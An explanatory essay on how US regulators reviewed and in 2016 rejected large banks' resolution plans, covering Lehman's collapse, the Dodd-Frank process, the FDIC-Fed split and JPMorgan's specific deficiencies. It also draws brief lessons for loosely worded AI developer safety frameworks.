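# How US regulators rejected banks' resolution plans, and what it suggests for vague AI safety frameworks

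## What a bank resolution plan is and what regulators can do about a bad one

A resolution plan, or living will, is a document in which a large bank explains how it could fail and go through bankruptcy without destabilizing the rest of the financial system. The largest banks operating in the United States have had to write these plans since 2012. The plans are reviewed by the Federal Reserve Board, which supervises the companies that own banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks. If both agencies agree that a plan is "not credible", they can send it back with a list of its flaws. A bank that does not fix its plan in time risks limits on its business and, some years later, an order to sell parts of itself. The agencies first used their joint power to reject plans in April 2016, against five banks. Some laws now require AI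 developers to write similar documents about severe risks from their models, so it is worth looking closely at how the banking version works.

A large American bank is usually a group of companies. The top company is a holding company, whose main business is owning other companies, and the companies it controls are its subsidiaries. Some groups have thousands of subsidiaries, according to *Resolution Plans* (2016), a review by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Capital is the part of a firm's funding that belongs to its owners, so losses reduce it before they affect the firm's lenders. Liquidity is cash, or things the firm can quickly sell for cash, that it uses to make payments when they are due. A bank can have capital and still lack liquidity if its assets exceed its debts but it doesn't have the cash to make this afternoon's payments.

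### Lehman Brothers, September 2008

Lehman Brothers was an investment bank that had invested heavily in commercial property, risky corporate loans and private equity. Through the summer of 2008 it looked for an investor or a buyer. FDIC (2011) describes the candidates with which Lehman failed to complete a deal, including a Korean state bank, MetLife, Bank of America and finally Barclays, which could not get British approval in time. Lehman also sketched a six-month wind-down, assuming that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York would help. On 14 September the New York Fed told Lehman that it would not fund the firm without the Barclays deal. The holding company filed for bankruptcy at 1:30 the next morning.

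Lehman had prepared very little for that filing. In *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, the New York Fed economists Fleming and Sarkar describe a group of 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries, party to more than 900,000 derivatives contracts (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a currency or a loan). Different bodies of law governed the holding company's bankruptcy and its American brokerage, and British law governed its London arm. Yet Lehman didn't hire bankruptcy lawyers until 10 September, five days before it filed.

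Lehman's managers deliberately delayed planning for bankruptcy because they still hoped to find a partner and thought that planning for bankruptcy would help cause it. Any single firm faces this problem, because lenders who hear that a bank has hired bankruptcy lawyers may well withdraw their money. Legally requiring every large bank to file a plan avoids the problem, because filing one is then no sign that a particular bank is in trouble.

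The cost of Lehman's lack of planning is disputed. The bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, reported that the abrupt filing destroyed as much as $75 billion of value. Fleming and Sarkar cite that figure but also record a contrary view, that Lehman lost little on its derivatives because its trading partners had overstated some claims, which the court later threw out.

The damage outside Lehman is easier to see. One money market fund, a type of fund that savers treat almost like a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt, and its investors asked for about $40 billion back within two days. Over the rest of that week, the FDIC reports, investors pulled roughly $310 billion out of US money market funds, or 15 percent of their assets. The Treasury ended up guaranteeing the funds.

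According to GAO, the government then gave several other troubled firms tens of billions of dollars in capital and other support because it feared what further bankruptcies would do. The Federal Reserve and FDIC later wrote in *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* that officials could only let an unprepared firm go through bankruptcy or prop it up.

### Why the banks write the plans themselves

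Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 with two tools, which Zhang (2026) distinguishes. The living will is supposed to let a large financial company go through ordinary bankruptcy without serious harm to everyone else. The "orderly liquidation authority" lets the FDIC take over such a company if it is failing, with emergency funding if necessary. A holding company's living will has to show how it would get through bankruptcy, and cannot offer an FDIC takeover as the plan.

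US banks write their own resolution plans, although international standards issued in 2011 expect regulators to write them, according to GAO. The Federal Reserve and FDIC argued in 2016 that much of a plan's value comes from how writing it affects the bank. Managers who must explain how they would take the group apart have to think about that when they open a subsidiary or decide where in the group to keep cash. The plans also show the FDIC how the firm is organized, in case it ever has to step in.

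The drawback is that a bank's managers have strong incentives to make optimistic assumptions and avoid expensive changes, which makes the regulators' review very important.

### Who files, and what goes into a plan

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires the plans, originally covered bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018, and the current text is in the U.S. Code under *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*. For foreign banks operating in the United States, the threshold applies to worldwide assets. The section also covers other financial companies that the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators, has placed under Federal Reserve supervision. There are currently no such companies, according to a speech published by the Office of the Comptroller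 of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks.

Congress itself asked for only three kinds of information:

- how the group protects its insured bank from the risks its other subsidiaries take
- a full description of who owns what within the group, and of its assets, debts and contracts
- which parts of the group guarantee one another's debts, who its major trading partners are, and to whom it has pledged collateral

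The law left the rest to the Federal Reserve and FDIC, which set out the details in a joint rule, *Resolution Plans Required* (2011). The rule centers on a "strategic analysis" of how the bank could go through bankruptcy in practice. The bank must name its material entities, meaning the subsidiaries and foreign offices that matter to its critical services or main businesses, and show which of them each service depends on. It must also say how much capital and liquidity each entity would need and where that would come from. The version now in force, *Resolution Plans* (2019) in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires the bank to estimate how long each important step would take, identify potential obstacles, and give a timeline for addressing them.

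A bank's resolution plan must allow for the bank failing in a severe downturn, although the agencies let the first plans assume ordinary conditions. The plan may not rely on extraordinary government support, such as a Treasury rescue. The bank's board of directors must approve the plan but doesn't have to vouch for every fact in it. In 2011, the agencies estimated that a first full plan would take 9,200 hours, or between four and five years of one person's working time.

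Each plan has a public section and a confidential one. The public section names the material entities and principal officers, gives financial totals, and describes the main businesses and, "at a high level", the strategy, including the range of possible buyers. A bank can write it largely from information that is already public. The detailed workings go in the confidential section. The Federal Reserve and FDIC argued that this material includes trade secrets, and that banks would provide less information, and of lower quality, if they expected it to be published. Both points are reasonable, but the result is that outsiders can read what a bank intends to do and can rarely check whether the numbers support it.

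### The test a plan has to meet

The agencies may reject a plan if they jointly determine that it is "not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution of the company" in bankruptcy. Either failing is sufficient grounds. On the natural reading, a plan is credible if a sensible reader should believe its assumptions, and it facilitates an orderly resolution if the financial system would withstand the bank's failure as long as the bank followed the plan. A plan can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, a bank might believably describe a liquidation that would ruin its trading partners. That plan is credible, but the resolution would not be orderly. Another bank might promise a smooth bankruptcy that depends on a rival buying its largest business over a weekend. That resolution would be orderly, but the plan is not credible because such a fast sale is hard to believe.

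The rule defines an "orderly" resolution only loosely. The bankruptcy must take no more than a "reasonable" time and must substantially reduce the risk of serious harm to American financial stability. The rule does not define "credible" at all. Commenters asked the Federal Reserve and FDIC to clarify that standard in 2011, and some proposed definitions, but the final rule did not include one. In April 2016 GAO observed that the Act gives regulators no direction on how to judge plans, and that the agencies had not disclosed the frameworks they were using. The agencies published an account of their framework the next day. They asked for reasonable assumptions with detailed support, an answer to each key obstacle, and a strategy the bank could carry out across a range of failures and market conditions.

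In practice, regulators have blurred the two grounds for rejecting a plan. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) states that each rejected plan was not credible or would not lead to an orderly resolution, without specifying which. A bank's revised plan, however, must both be credible and lead to an orderly resolution.

The agencies grade a plan's weaknesses by how badly they threaten its feasibility. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a deficiency as a weakness that both agencies agree could make the plan unworkable, alone or combined with other parts of the plan. A shortcoming is a weakness that raises questions about feasibility but that the agencies do not both consider a deficiency. The bank must address a shortcoming by its next plan, or the agencies may upgrade it to a deficiency. They can also find a deficiency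 without earlier warning.

Passing review means only that the two agencies have not jointly found fault with a plan, not that they have approved it or that it would work. The agencies must review every plan, but GAO points out that neither the Act nor the rule requires them to decide each time whether it is credible. They have also conceded that preparation cannot guarantee a smooth resolution. Nobody could enforce the plan if the bank failed. It does not bind a bankruptcy court, and nobody can sue a bank for departing from it.

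### From a bad plan to a forced sale

The sanctions come in a fixed order, which the U.S. Code and the joint rule set out between them.

1. Both agencies find that the plan fails the test. If only one of them objects, there is no rejection, and they treat the weakness as a shortcoming.
2. They notify the bank in writing of the deficiencies.
3. The bank submits a revised plan, normally within 90 days, though the agencies can set a shorter or longer period. It must explain what it has changed, what it will alter in its business or structure and by when, and why it thinks the plan now passes.
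4. If the bank misses the deadline, or both agencies find that the revision does not cure the deficiencies, they may impose stricter requirements for capital, liquidity or leverage (how much the bank borrows relative to its capital). They may instead, or as well, restrict the growth, activities or operations of the bank or any subsidiary.
5. If the bank has still not cured the deficiencies two years after those measures began, the agencies may order it to sell particular assets or businesses. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council and conclude that the sale is necessary for an orderly bankruptcy.

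Once the agencies have made a joint finding, they must notify the bank, and the bank must submit a revised plan. The agencies "may" also impose penalties, but they don't have to. Because both agencies must agree to impose restrictions, a disagreement between them protects the bank until restrictions are in place. After that, a disagreement hurts the bank, because the restrictions end only when both agencies agree that it has fixed the deficiencies.

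With a 90-day resubmission, the procedure takes at least two and a quarter years to get from a notice of deficiencies to an order to sell anything. That would be far too slow for a bank on the edge of collapse, but a bank that has to reorganize hundreds of subsidiaries could not do it in a month anyway. The intermediate penalties also help in the meantime, because more capital or liquidity makes a bank less likely to fail, whatever the state of its plan.

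### The AI counterpart

An AI safety framework sets out how a developer will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, describes two main components. The developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it would be too risky to continue without more protection. It also commits to safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or to a halt if the safeguards look insufficient. Like a living will, a framework is a company's own plan for trouble that has not yet arrived. Frameworks are often loosely worded. Pistillo gives the example of OpenAI's 2023 framework, which used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and reasonable people could disagree about what that covers. Under British government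 guidance, thresholds should be specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. If a framework promises only "appropriate safeguards as risks emerge", a regulator may think the developer has done far too little, but it cannot show that the developer broke its promise, because the promise didn't specify a threshold, an action or a date.

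## 2012 to 2015: early plans, general guidance and a split between the regulators

Eleven banks filed the first resolution plans in July 2012. Seven were American: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and State Street. Four were European with large American businesses: Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and UBS. The Federal Reserve and FDIC later wrote that these plans had "significant gaps". In April 2013 they issued general guidance for the next round, rather than writing to each bank about its own plan. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Key Takeaways from Regulatory Guidance to First-Round Filers of U.S. Resolution Plans* (2013), described this as the first significant formal feedback on the plans.

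In *Agencies provide additional instructions for submission of some resolution plans* (2013), the Federal Reserve and FDIC asked for more detail on what could obstruct a bankruptcy, and for analysis to support the banks' strategies and assumptions. This suggests the first plans had too little of either. The agencies also gave the banks three extra months, until October 2013, to file their second plans.

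### The five obstacles

The version for American banks, the FDIC and Federal Reserve's *Guidance for 2013 §165(d) Annual Resolution Plan Submissions by Domestic Covered Companies*, told each bank to address five obstacles to an orderly resolution:

- Multiple competing insolvencies. A global bank's failure can put its subsidiaries before several courts and authorities at once, under different laws, as Lehman's did. If a bank planned to put only its holding company into bankruptcy, it had to explain how the surviving subsidiaries would still get capital, cash, data and services.
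- Global cooperation. Foreign regulators may "ring-fence" a failing bank's local assets, which means stopping them from leaving the country. The bank had to list, country by country, what each authority would need to do or refrain from doing, and what would happen if it didn't cooperate.
- Operations and interconnectedness. One subsidiary may run on another's computers and staff, and all of them depend on payment systems and clearing houses that may cut off a failing member. The bank had to say how it would cope with losing access to each of its 20 most important providers of this kind.
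- Counterparty actions. The bank's trading partners may cancel so many derivatives and short-term loans at once that they disrupt the market. The bank had to explain how it would handle the contractual rights of its ten largest derivatives partners.
- Funding and liquidity. A subsidiary can run out of cash even if the group as a whole has enough, because the money is stuck in another country or because lenders suddenly demand more collateral. The bank had to produce a schedule of its cash needs over the course of the resolution.

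The guidance also limited what a bank could assume. The bank had to plan for no more than 30 days between the start of the crisis and the bankruptcy filing, and it could not count on borrowing without collateral just before it filed. It had to justify any assumption that was not on the agencies' list. If it proposed a project to remove an obstacle, it had to give the budget, staffing, main milestones and expected completion dates.

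This guidance was much more specific than the 2011 rule, but most of its instructions were to "describe", "discuss" or "identify" something. It did not specify how much cash was enough or what kind of corporate structure was simple enough. A bank could answer most of it with a longer document and a list of projects, without first changing anything about itself.

### The verdict of August 2014

The banks filed their second plans in October 2013 and waited ten months for a response. In the meantime they had to file a third set, in July 2014, without knowing what was wrong with the second.

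That month Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out to Janet Yellen, the Federal Reserve chair, that the Fed had not rejected any of JPMorgan's plans. She asked whether Yellen could honestly say that the bank could be resolved under those plans without threatening the economy or needing a bailout. JPMorgan had 3,391 subsidiaries to Lehman's 209, and about four times Lehman's assets, according to *Sen. Warren Questions Fed Chair Yellen on Oversight of Big Banks* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2014). Yellen replied that the process was complex and that reviewers had to go through thousands of pages, as reported in American Banker's *Yellen challenged by lawmakers on credibility of living wills*.

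Three weeks later, on 5 August, the Federal Reserve and FDIC published *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014), which acknowledged some improvements and described two common faults. The banks had made unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, trading partners, investors, clearing houses and regulators would behave. They had also failed to make, "or even to identify", the changes in structure and practice that an orderly resolution would need.

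The FDIC's board concluded that all eleven plans were not credible and would not facilitate an orderly resolution. The Federal Reserve Board said only that the banks must take immediate action and show it in their 2015 plans. Because the law requires a joint finding, the FDIC's vote had no legal effect. Norton (2014), a member of the FDIC's board, voted for the finding but pointed out in *Statement of Jeremiah O. Norton* that it would not produce a notice of deficiencies, so no bank had to resubmit its plan and none faced sanctions.

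The agencies split again over three other foreign banks, whose 2014 plans the FDIC alone found not credible, and over Citigroup in 2024.

### Why the agencies disagreed

The two agencies disagreed mainly about whether to reject the plans yet. FDIC officials told GAO that the agencies had identified the problems together and settled which ones mattered most "with little dissension".

The Federal Reserve (2014) gave its reasons in a separate statement, which Yellen and four other governors voted for. When the agencies issued the 2011 rule, they had said they did not expect to find the "initial resolution plan iterations" deficient, because those plans would be a foundation for better ones. The Board took this to cover the second round. The plural "iterations" supports that reading, though the agencies had never said how many rounds they meant. The Board added that the agencies had not yet given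 the banks joint guidance on the faults of the 2013 plans, and that the new letters would specify what each bank had to fix. If a bank then failed to make those fixes, the Board expected to find its 2015 plan deficient.

The most critical official at the FDIC was its vice chairman, Thomas Hoenig. Hoenig (2014) said in *Credibility of the 2013 Living Wills Submitted By First Wave Filers* that the plans offered no credible path through bankruptcy without unrealistic assumptions and "direct or indirect public support". No bank had shown where it would get the private loans needed to keep operating in bankruptcy. He thought it would be foolish to assume that foreign countries would let cash leave during a crisis. He also complained that the largest banks were generally bigger and more complicated than before 2008, and that they had nearly 22 dollars of assets for every dollar of capital, compared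 with about 12 in the rest of the industry.

The last two complaints are about the banks more than their plans. They are still relevant to the statutory test, since a heavily indebted bank has less time to prepare once it gets into trouble, but no bank could have addressed them by writing a better plan.

Hoenig rejected the excuse that regulators had given too little guidance. He said that bankruptcy law was guidance, and that many of these banks employed experts who planned restructurings for other companies. The second point is stronger, because bankruptcy law sets out how a case proceeds but not which assumptions about a foreign regulator the Federal Reserve will accept.

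The FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, took a milder position. In *Issuance of Joint Letters to the First-Wave Resolution Plan Filers*, Gruenberg (2014) didn't mention the finding. He called the joint letters the most important step so far, because they directed the banks to make specific changes.

### What the letters demanded

The August 2014 letters required each bank to show "significant progress" by July 2015 on its individual shortcomings and on five general tasks:

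- simplify its legal structure, so that subsidiaries matched lines of business
- organize its holding company in a way that would help in a resolution
- amend its financial contracts so that trading partners could not cancel them immediately when it failed
- make sure that services shared between subsidiaries would continue
- show that it could produce reliable information quickly

These tasks required much more than description. For example, the Federal Reserve and FDIC told each bank to write criteria for a simpler legal structure, test its existing subsidiaries against them and make adjustments. The criteria were also meant to produce options for selling or closing parts of the bank in various market conditions. Each bank had to estimate the capital and liquidity its material entities would need, and explain how it would cover any gap. It also had to identify triggers that would make its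 directors act in time.

The agencies now talked to the banks much more. They met each one in September 2014 and in December offered to review parts of the 2015 plans in advance. In February 2015 they sent written comments, which GAO found were specific to each company. For instance, they told banks when an assumption was not allowed or not properly supported. According to a later letter to JPMorgan from the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016), the agencies also asked in February for conservative assumptions and said that banks should generally finish the remaining work by July 2017.

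The banks therefore had to make progress by July 2015 and be more or less done by July 2017. Cleary Gottlieb (2014) had already noted that the agencies were not asking them to fix the problems completely in their 2015 plans.

But the 2014 letters also warned that the agencies could jointly find a bank's 2015 plan not credible if the bank did not make "demonstrable progress" on its shortcomings and the other required actions. When the agencies reviewed the 2015 plans, they compared what each bank had completed by the filing date with its schedule for finishing everything. In April 2016, they stated that a lack of demonstrable progress in an area covered by the letters could itself be the basis for a deficiency. Bank of New York Mellon, State Street and Wells Fargo all received deficiencies for "insufficient progress" in identifying shared services and arranging backups.

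Specific written requests made a plan's failings easier for the agencies to prove. A bank can always argue that its assumptions are reasonable, because nobody can test whether a plan would work in a bankruptcy that hasn't happened. It is much harder for the bank to dispute whether it has listed its shared services if the regulators asked for that list in writing a year earlier.

Vague requests work less well. One bank told GAO that it did not know what the agencies meant by a "rational and less complex legal structure". JPMorgan answered that request with a set of "Target-State Principles". These were criteria, as the 2014 letter had asked for, but in 2016 the agencies objected that several of them left the bank free to add complexity without considering its effect on a resolution. The two sides had different ideas of what the criteria were for.

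Wells Fargo was on a slightly later schedule and at first did better than the eleven. In November 2014 both agencies found shortcomings in its plan, but neither found a deficiency. According to the FDIC's *Title I Resolution Plan Review Update* (2014), they thought the plan provided a basis for a strategy that could reduce the risk to the country if the bank developed it fully. In 2016 the agencies rejected the bank's next plan, along with those of four other banks.

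### GAO's review

GAO examined the first three years of reviews in its April 2016 report, GAO-16-341. It interviewed officials at both agencies, 25 of the companies that had to file plans, and 20 lawyers, investors, academics and others.

GAO found that the banks did not know how the agencies decided whether a plan was credible. The FDIC had a framework, which it treated as confidential, with three main questions: whether the plan would work, whether the company could carry it out, and whether the company had made planning part of its governance. The Federal Reserve was still finishing its own framework in early 2016, months into the review of the 2015 plans. Officials said that assessing credibility required judgment because the same weakness could matter much more at one bank than at another.

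Nearly all of the eight larger companies that discussed the standard with GAO thought it subjective. Two said that there was more than one way to resolve a bank and that they couldn't tell which ways the agencies would accept. The feedback was confidential, so banks could not compare what they were told. Agency staff also warned that their comments did not bind the agencies' boards, so a bank could fix every problem they raised and still have its plan rejected.

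GAO calculated that the agencies took between 5 and 13 months to respond to a round of plans, and about 9 on average. Plans were due every year, so an average response left a bank about three months to act on the comments, and some banks needed all of that time just to get their directors' approval. One regulator thought six months would be ideal. The agencies gave the eleven banks' 2014 plans only an abbreviated review, because the banks had written them before getting comments on the previous ones.

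GAO made three recommendations. It wanted the agencies to publish their assessment frameworks, to replace the annual filing requirement with something slower, and to disclose how they chose which smaller companies could file much shorter plans. (They had let 90 companies do so in 2015, all of them foreign banks with limited American operations.)

The agencies agreed and acted quickly. The next day, they published an account of their framework and released the feedback letters with limited redactions. They had previously treated such letters as confidential, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They also gave the eight largest American banks an extra year to file their next full plans, and in June they published the criteria for shorter plans. GAO has marked all three recommendations as implemented, although it had asked for a rule change on the filing cycle and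 cites only postponed deadlines.

### Too lenient, or not clear enough?

The agencies may have tolerated bad plans for too long. The banks filed three rounds without a joint rejection, even though one of the two agencies had formally concluded that the second round failed the legal test. American Banker's *Warren presses Yellen over living will determinations* reports that Warren later criticized the Federal Reserve for not joining that finding. In *Wall Street's Biggest Banks Purposefully Flunk 'Living Will' Test* (2014), the campaign group Better Markets accused the banks of failing deliberately, because workable plans would end their chances of a bailout. Banks do have that incentive, but a bank that didn't understand the instructions might have filed much the same plan.

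On the other reading, the agencies could not fairly reject a plan before saying what they wanted. Cleary Gottlieb, whose memo puts the banks' side well, complained that the eleven banks had filed three plans before getting any meaningful feedback. The firm found it odd that some smaller companies, which started later, had received more. GlobalCapital's *What a way to make a living (will)* was scathing about the banks' plans but argued that public trial and error was a poor way for banks to learn.

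The banks had fair warning about one of the two faults of August 2014, their unsupported assumptions about foreign regulators. In the 2013 guidance, regulators had already told banks to justify their assumptions and to work out what they would do if foreign regulators did not cooperate. The Federal Reserve's statement still lists "unsupported expectations regarding the international resolution process" among the common faults of the plans that followed, so a joint rejection on that point would have been reasonable. The case for rejecting plans over corporate structure is weaker, because the agencies did not tell the banks they had to simplify until August 2014, and even then not very clearly.

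A rejection is also less drastic than the fairness argument implies. The bank gets a list of deficiencies and time to fix them before any penalty, so the rejection is a form of notice.

Still, the slow and general feedback probably did more harm than the decision not to reject. The eleven banks filed their first plans in July 2012 and got their first individual letters 25 months later. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that they could be more specific only once they knew the companies better. That plausibly explains the first year of the delay, but hardly the second. Even with the extra time, the plans did not satisfy the FDIC's vice chairman. Hoenig (2016), in *FDIC Board Meeting Statement of Vice Chairman Thomas M. Hoenig*, said that none of the eight large American banks had yet shown in its 2015 plan that it could go through bankruptcy in an orderly way.

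## April 2016: five plans rejected, and the reasons given

On 13 April 2016 the agencies announced their findings on the plans that eight large American banks had filed the previous July. They jointly rejected five of them, which they had never done before. The announcement from the Federal Reserve and FDIC and the summaries published with it give these results:

| Bank | Who found that the plan failed the legal test | Joint deficiencies | Due by 1 October 2016 |
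|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Both agencies | 2 | Repairs |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Both agencies | 3 | Repairs |
| JPMorgan Chase | Both agencies | 4 | Repairs |
| State Street | Both agencies | 4 | Repairs |
| Wells Fargo | Both agencies | 3 | Repairs |
| Goldman Sachs | FDIC only | None | Progress report |
| Morgan Stanley | Federal Reserve Board only | None | Progress report |
| Citigroup | Neither agency | None | Progress report |

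The five rejected banks had about five and a half months to fix their plans, rather than the usual 90 days, and could file a targeted submission on the fixes instead of a full plan. All eight banks had to file a full new plan in July 2017. Every bank except Wells Fargo also had shortcomings to address by then. JPMorgan, for example, had to report its progress on them in its October 2016 submission.

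Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley escaped rejection because each agency objected to a different bank's plan. In the letter to Goldman Sachs, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) listed three weaknesses that only the FDIC considered deficiencies: the bank's estimate of how much cash its subsidiaries would need, its plan for winding down derivatives, and its triggers for action. In the letter to Morgan Stanley, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) listed one weakness that only the Federal Reserve Board considered a deficiency. Morgan Stanley relied heavily on moving cash around the group in a crisis, and supervisors calculated that its subsidiaries would probably run short by much more than the parent could supply. The agencies did not explain in either letter why they disagreed, though each board voted unanimously for its own findings.

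### How the agencies reviewed the plans

The Federal Reserve and FDIC each reviewed every plan independently. By their account, some teams studied one bank's whole plan, others studied one issue across all the banks, and oversight teams checked for consistent treatment. The agencies then reconciled their findings and wrote joint letters.

Six of the eight banks had chosen a strategy called "single point of entry", and much of what the regulators looked for depends on it. Under this strategy, only the holding company goes bankrupt. Shortly before it files, it passes capital and cash to its important subsidiaries. These stay open, and managers can sell them or wind them down outside the bankruptcy court. The holding company's shareholders and long-term lenders bear the losses. The strategy fails if the holding company waits too long and has too little left to pass down, or if the money is somewhere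 it can't reach.

The other two banks, Wells Fargo and Bank of New York Mellon, planned for the FDIC to take over their insured banks and move the business into a "bridge bank". A bridge bank is a temporary bank that keeps services running until the FDIC can sell it or break it up.

The agencies assessed seven main areas:

- Capital. The bank needed enough to support every subsidiary that had to keep operating, and a way to deliver it that the parent's creditors could not block.
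- Liquidity. It had to forecast how much cash it would need and where in the group, and to use that forecast in deciding when to file for bankruptcy.
- Governance mechanisms. Its triggers had to detect trouble early enough for directors to prepare and then act.
- Operational capabilities. It had to track its collateral, produce reliable data for each subsidiary, keep making payments, and keep shared and outsourced services running.
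- Legal entity rationalization. This means simplifying the group's web of subsidiaries so that its parts can be separated or sold. The bank needed criteria for doing so, and real options for selling businesses.
- Derivatives and trading activities. It had to support its strategy for shrinking or closing its trading business with complete analysis, including of the effect on other firms.
- Responsiveness. It had to have followed the agencies' earlier feedback.

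The agencies listed no deficiencies under responsiveness. But according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Judgment on 2015 Domestic First Wave Resolution Plans* (2016), failing to respond to earlier feedback appeared to count against banks in the other areas, wherever the agencies complained of insufficient progress.

The agencies also credited the banks with real changes. All eight, including the five whose plans were rejected, had signed an industry protocol under which trading partners temporarily give up some of their rights to cancel derivatives when a bank fails. Many had rewritten contracts so that suppliers would keep serving them as long as they kept paying.

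### JPMorgan Chase: liquidity

In the letter to JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) found deficiencies in four of the seven areas. The agencies blacked out dollar amounts, the names of some subsidiaries and parts of the bank's own wording in the published version, but most of the reasoning is still easy to follow.

JPMorgan called its strategy "recap and shrink". The holding company would recapitalize its main bank and its brokerage subsidiaries (replace the capital they had lost) and then file for bankruptcy. The subsidiaries would gradually run down their trading.

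The agencies first objected that JPMorgan could not show that the cash for this would be where it was needed. The parent planned to send money to its subsidiaries just before it filed for bankruptcy. Some of that money was in foreign parts of the group, including a deposit at one branch. If the local regulator stopped the money leaving, the parent might not be able to support the subsidiaries that the strategy depended on. The branch was also likely to lose a lot of cash in a crisis, because outside firms and other JPMorgan companies had claims on it. JPMorgan also seemed to have changed where it kept its cash after submitting the plan, which left the agencies unsure what model it was following.

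They ordered JPMorgan to build a new one. For each material entity, the model had to start with the assets that the entity could quickly turn into cash and subtract the net amount that would flow out in a crisis lasting at least 30 days. Three rules made the model strict:

- Money owed to another JPMorgan company counted like money owed to a stranger. If one subsidiary had lent to another overnight without collateral, the model had to assume that the lender would want the money back the next day.
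- A surplus in one subsidiary could not cover a shortage in another, or add to the parent's resources.
- The parent had to hold enough liquid assets to cover all the shortages added together.

Suppose that after 30 days one subsidiary would have $10 billion to spare, a second would be $6 billion short and a third $3 billion short. The group as a whole would have $1 billion more than it needs. Under the agencies' rules, the $10 billion can't offset the other subsidiaries' shortfalls, so the parent needs $9 billion to cover them. The rules matter most for a bank with a lot of cash in countries whose regulators might keep it there.

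The agencies did not want JPMorgan to put all its cash in the subsidiaries beforehand either, because the parent needs a reserve in case a subsidiary needs more than expected. The bank had to balance the cash held at the parent against the cash placed in subsidiaries, compare the results of the old and new models, and explain how it had changed its funding as a result. The last requirement made it harder to satisfy the agencies by improving the model alone.

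The second half of the liquidity deficiency concerned the period after the bankruptcy filing. JPMorgan had forecast daily cash for only the first seven and last four days of the "runway", the period of decline before the filing, and for only the first three days after the filing. A subsidiary's greatest need for cash could easily fall on a day without a forecast. The agencies asked for the minimum cash each material entity would need to operate, and for its peak daily need over the whole period until it was stable. JPMorgan's directors were supposed to use the total to decide when to file, because they would have to file while the group still had that much cash.

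### JPMorgan Chase: legal structure and sale options

The second deficiency was in JPMorgan's criteria for simplifying its structure. The criteria gave managers wide discretion to allow more complexity, and the agencies worried that managers would use this discretion to favor everyday business needs over resolution. Some of the criteria did not address complexity.

The criteria also didn't require a structure that made it easy to recapitalize subsidiaries. The agencies gave the example of JPMorgan's British brokerage, which the group's main American bank owned through several layers of intermediate companies. Passing capital through those layers could be slow. The parent could put money straight into the brokerage instead, but this might trigger legal limits on dealings between an insured bank and its affiliates, and the brokerage relied on the bank for funding. The agencies asked JPMorgan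 to analyze the problem under a range of failure scenarios but did not tell it which route to choose.

JPMorgan's options for selling businesses were weak too. For one business, it properly analyzed only one obstacle to a sale, its contracts with key vendors. It named other obstacles, including regulatory approvals and communication with clients, but wrote that they "would need to be addressed at the time of the transaction". The agencies called JPMorgan's discussion of potential buyers and the structure of a sale "generic" because it could apply to any business line.

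Such text is hard to call false, because regulatory approval is an obstacle and a bank would have to deal with it when it sold the business. But a failing bank may have only days to find a buyer, and the plan would not have saved it any time.

The agencies ordered JPMorgan to write "clear and actionable" criteria, include recapitalization in them, and set up procedures for applying them continuously. For each sale option, the bank had to analyze the full range of obstacles for that business, identify potential buyers and provide a detailed project plan.

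### JPMorgan Chase: derivatives

The third deficiency was the assumption that other firms would keep trading with JPMorgan's brokerage subsidiaries. JPMorgan expected the subsidiaries to shrink their trading gradually after the parent gave them capital and cash, but it had not analyzed what would happen if trading partners refused to deal with them, for example after a credit rating downgrade. The assumption was especially risky because the plan also had a liquidity deficiency, so regulators could not be sure that the subsidiaries would receive the parent's support.

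JPMorgan had to write a playbook setting out who would do what, and when, to keep or regain investment-grade ratings. It also had to estimate the cost of an active wind-down, in which it would sell or cancel its derivatives instead of waiting for them to expire. The estimate had to allow for contracts that are hard to transfer to another firm and for the time needed to get trading partners' consent.

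The agencies attached blank tables for this. In the summary table, JPMorgan had to enter the face value of each material entity's derivatives at the start, how much would disappear through cancellation, expiry, transfer to other firms or anything else, and how much would remain at the end. It also had to enter the resulting profits or losses and the effects on liquidity. Other tables separated contracts with outside firms from contracts between JPMorgan companies. The agencies fixed the start date at 31 March 2016 and required the wind-down to last between 12 and 18 months after the bankruptcy filing.

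The entries have to add up:

starting derivatives − cancellations − expiries − transfers − other reductions = derivatives left over

With this equation, reviewers could see immediately if a bank had left part of its portfolio out of the plan. Goldman Sachs had done something similar when, according to the agencies' letter, it did not explain how it would keep, sell or wind down a significant volume of its derivatives. A bank can still fill in the tables with optimistic guesses, but it has to make each guess openly and for a particular subsidiary.

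### JPMorgan Chase: playbooks and triggers

The fourth deficiency concerned the decisions of JPMorgan's directors. Their playbooks listed many actions to take as the bank approached failure but did not tie them to specific triggers. The bank also had not connected its estimates of how much capital and liquidity the subsidiaries would need to the decision to file for bankruptcy. The directors could therefore follow the playbook and still file with too little money left for the subsidiaries. The agencies also questioned whether they would hear about the bank's condition in time.

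Directors who still hope for a buyer may put off preparing for bankruptcy, as Lehman's managers did. A trigger makes delay harder because it commits the directors in advance to acting at a certain point.

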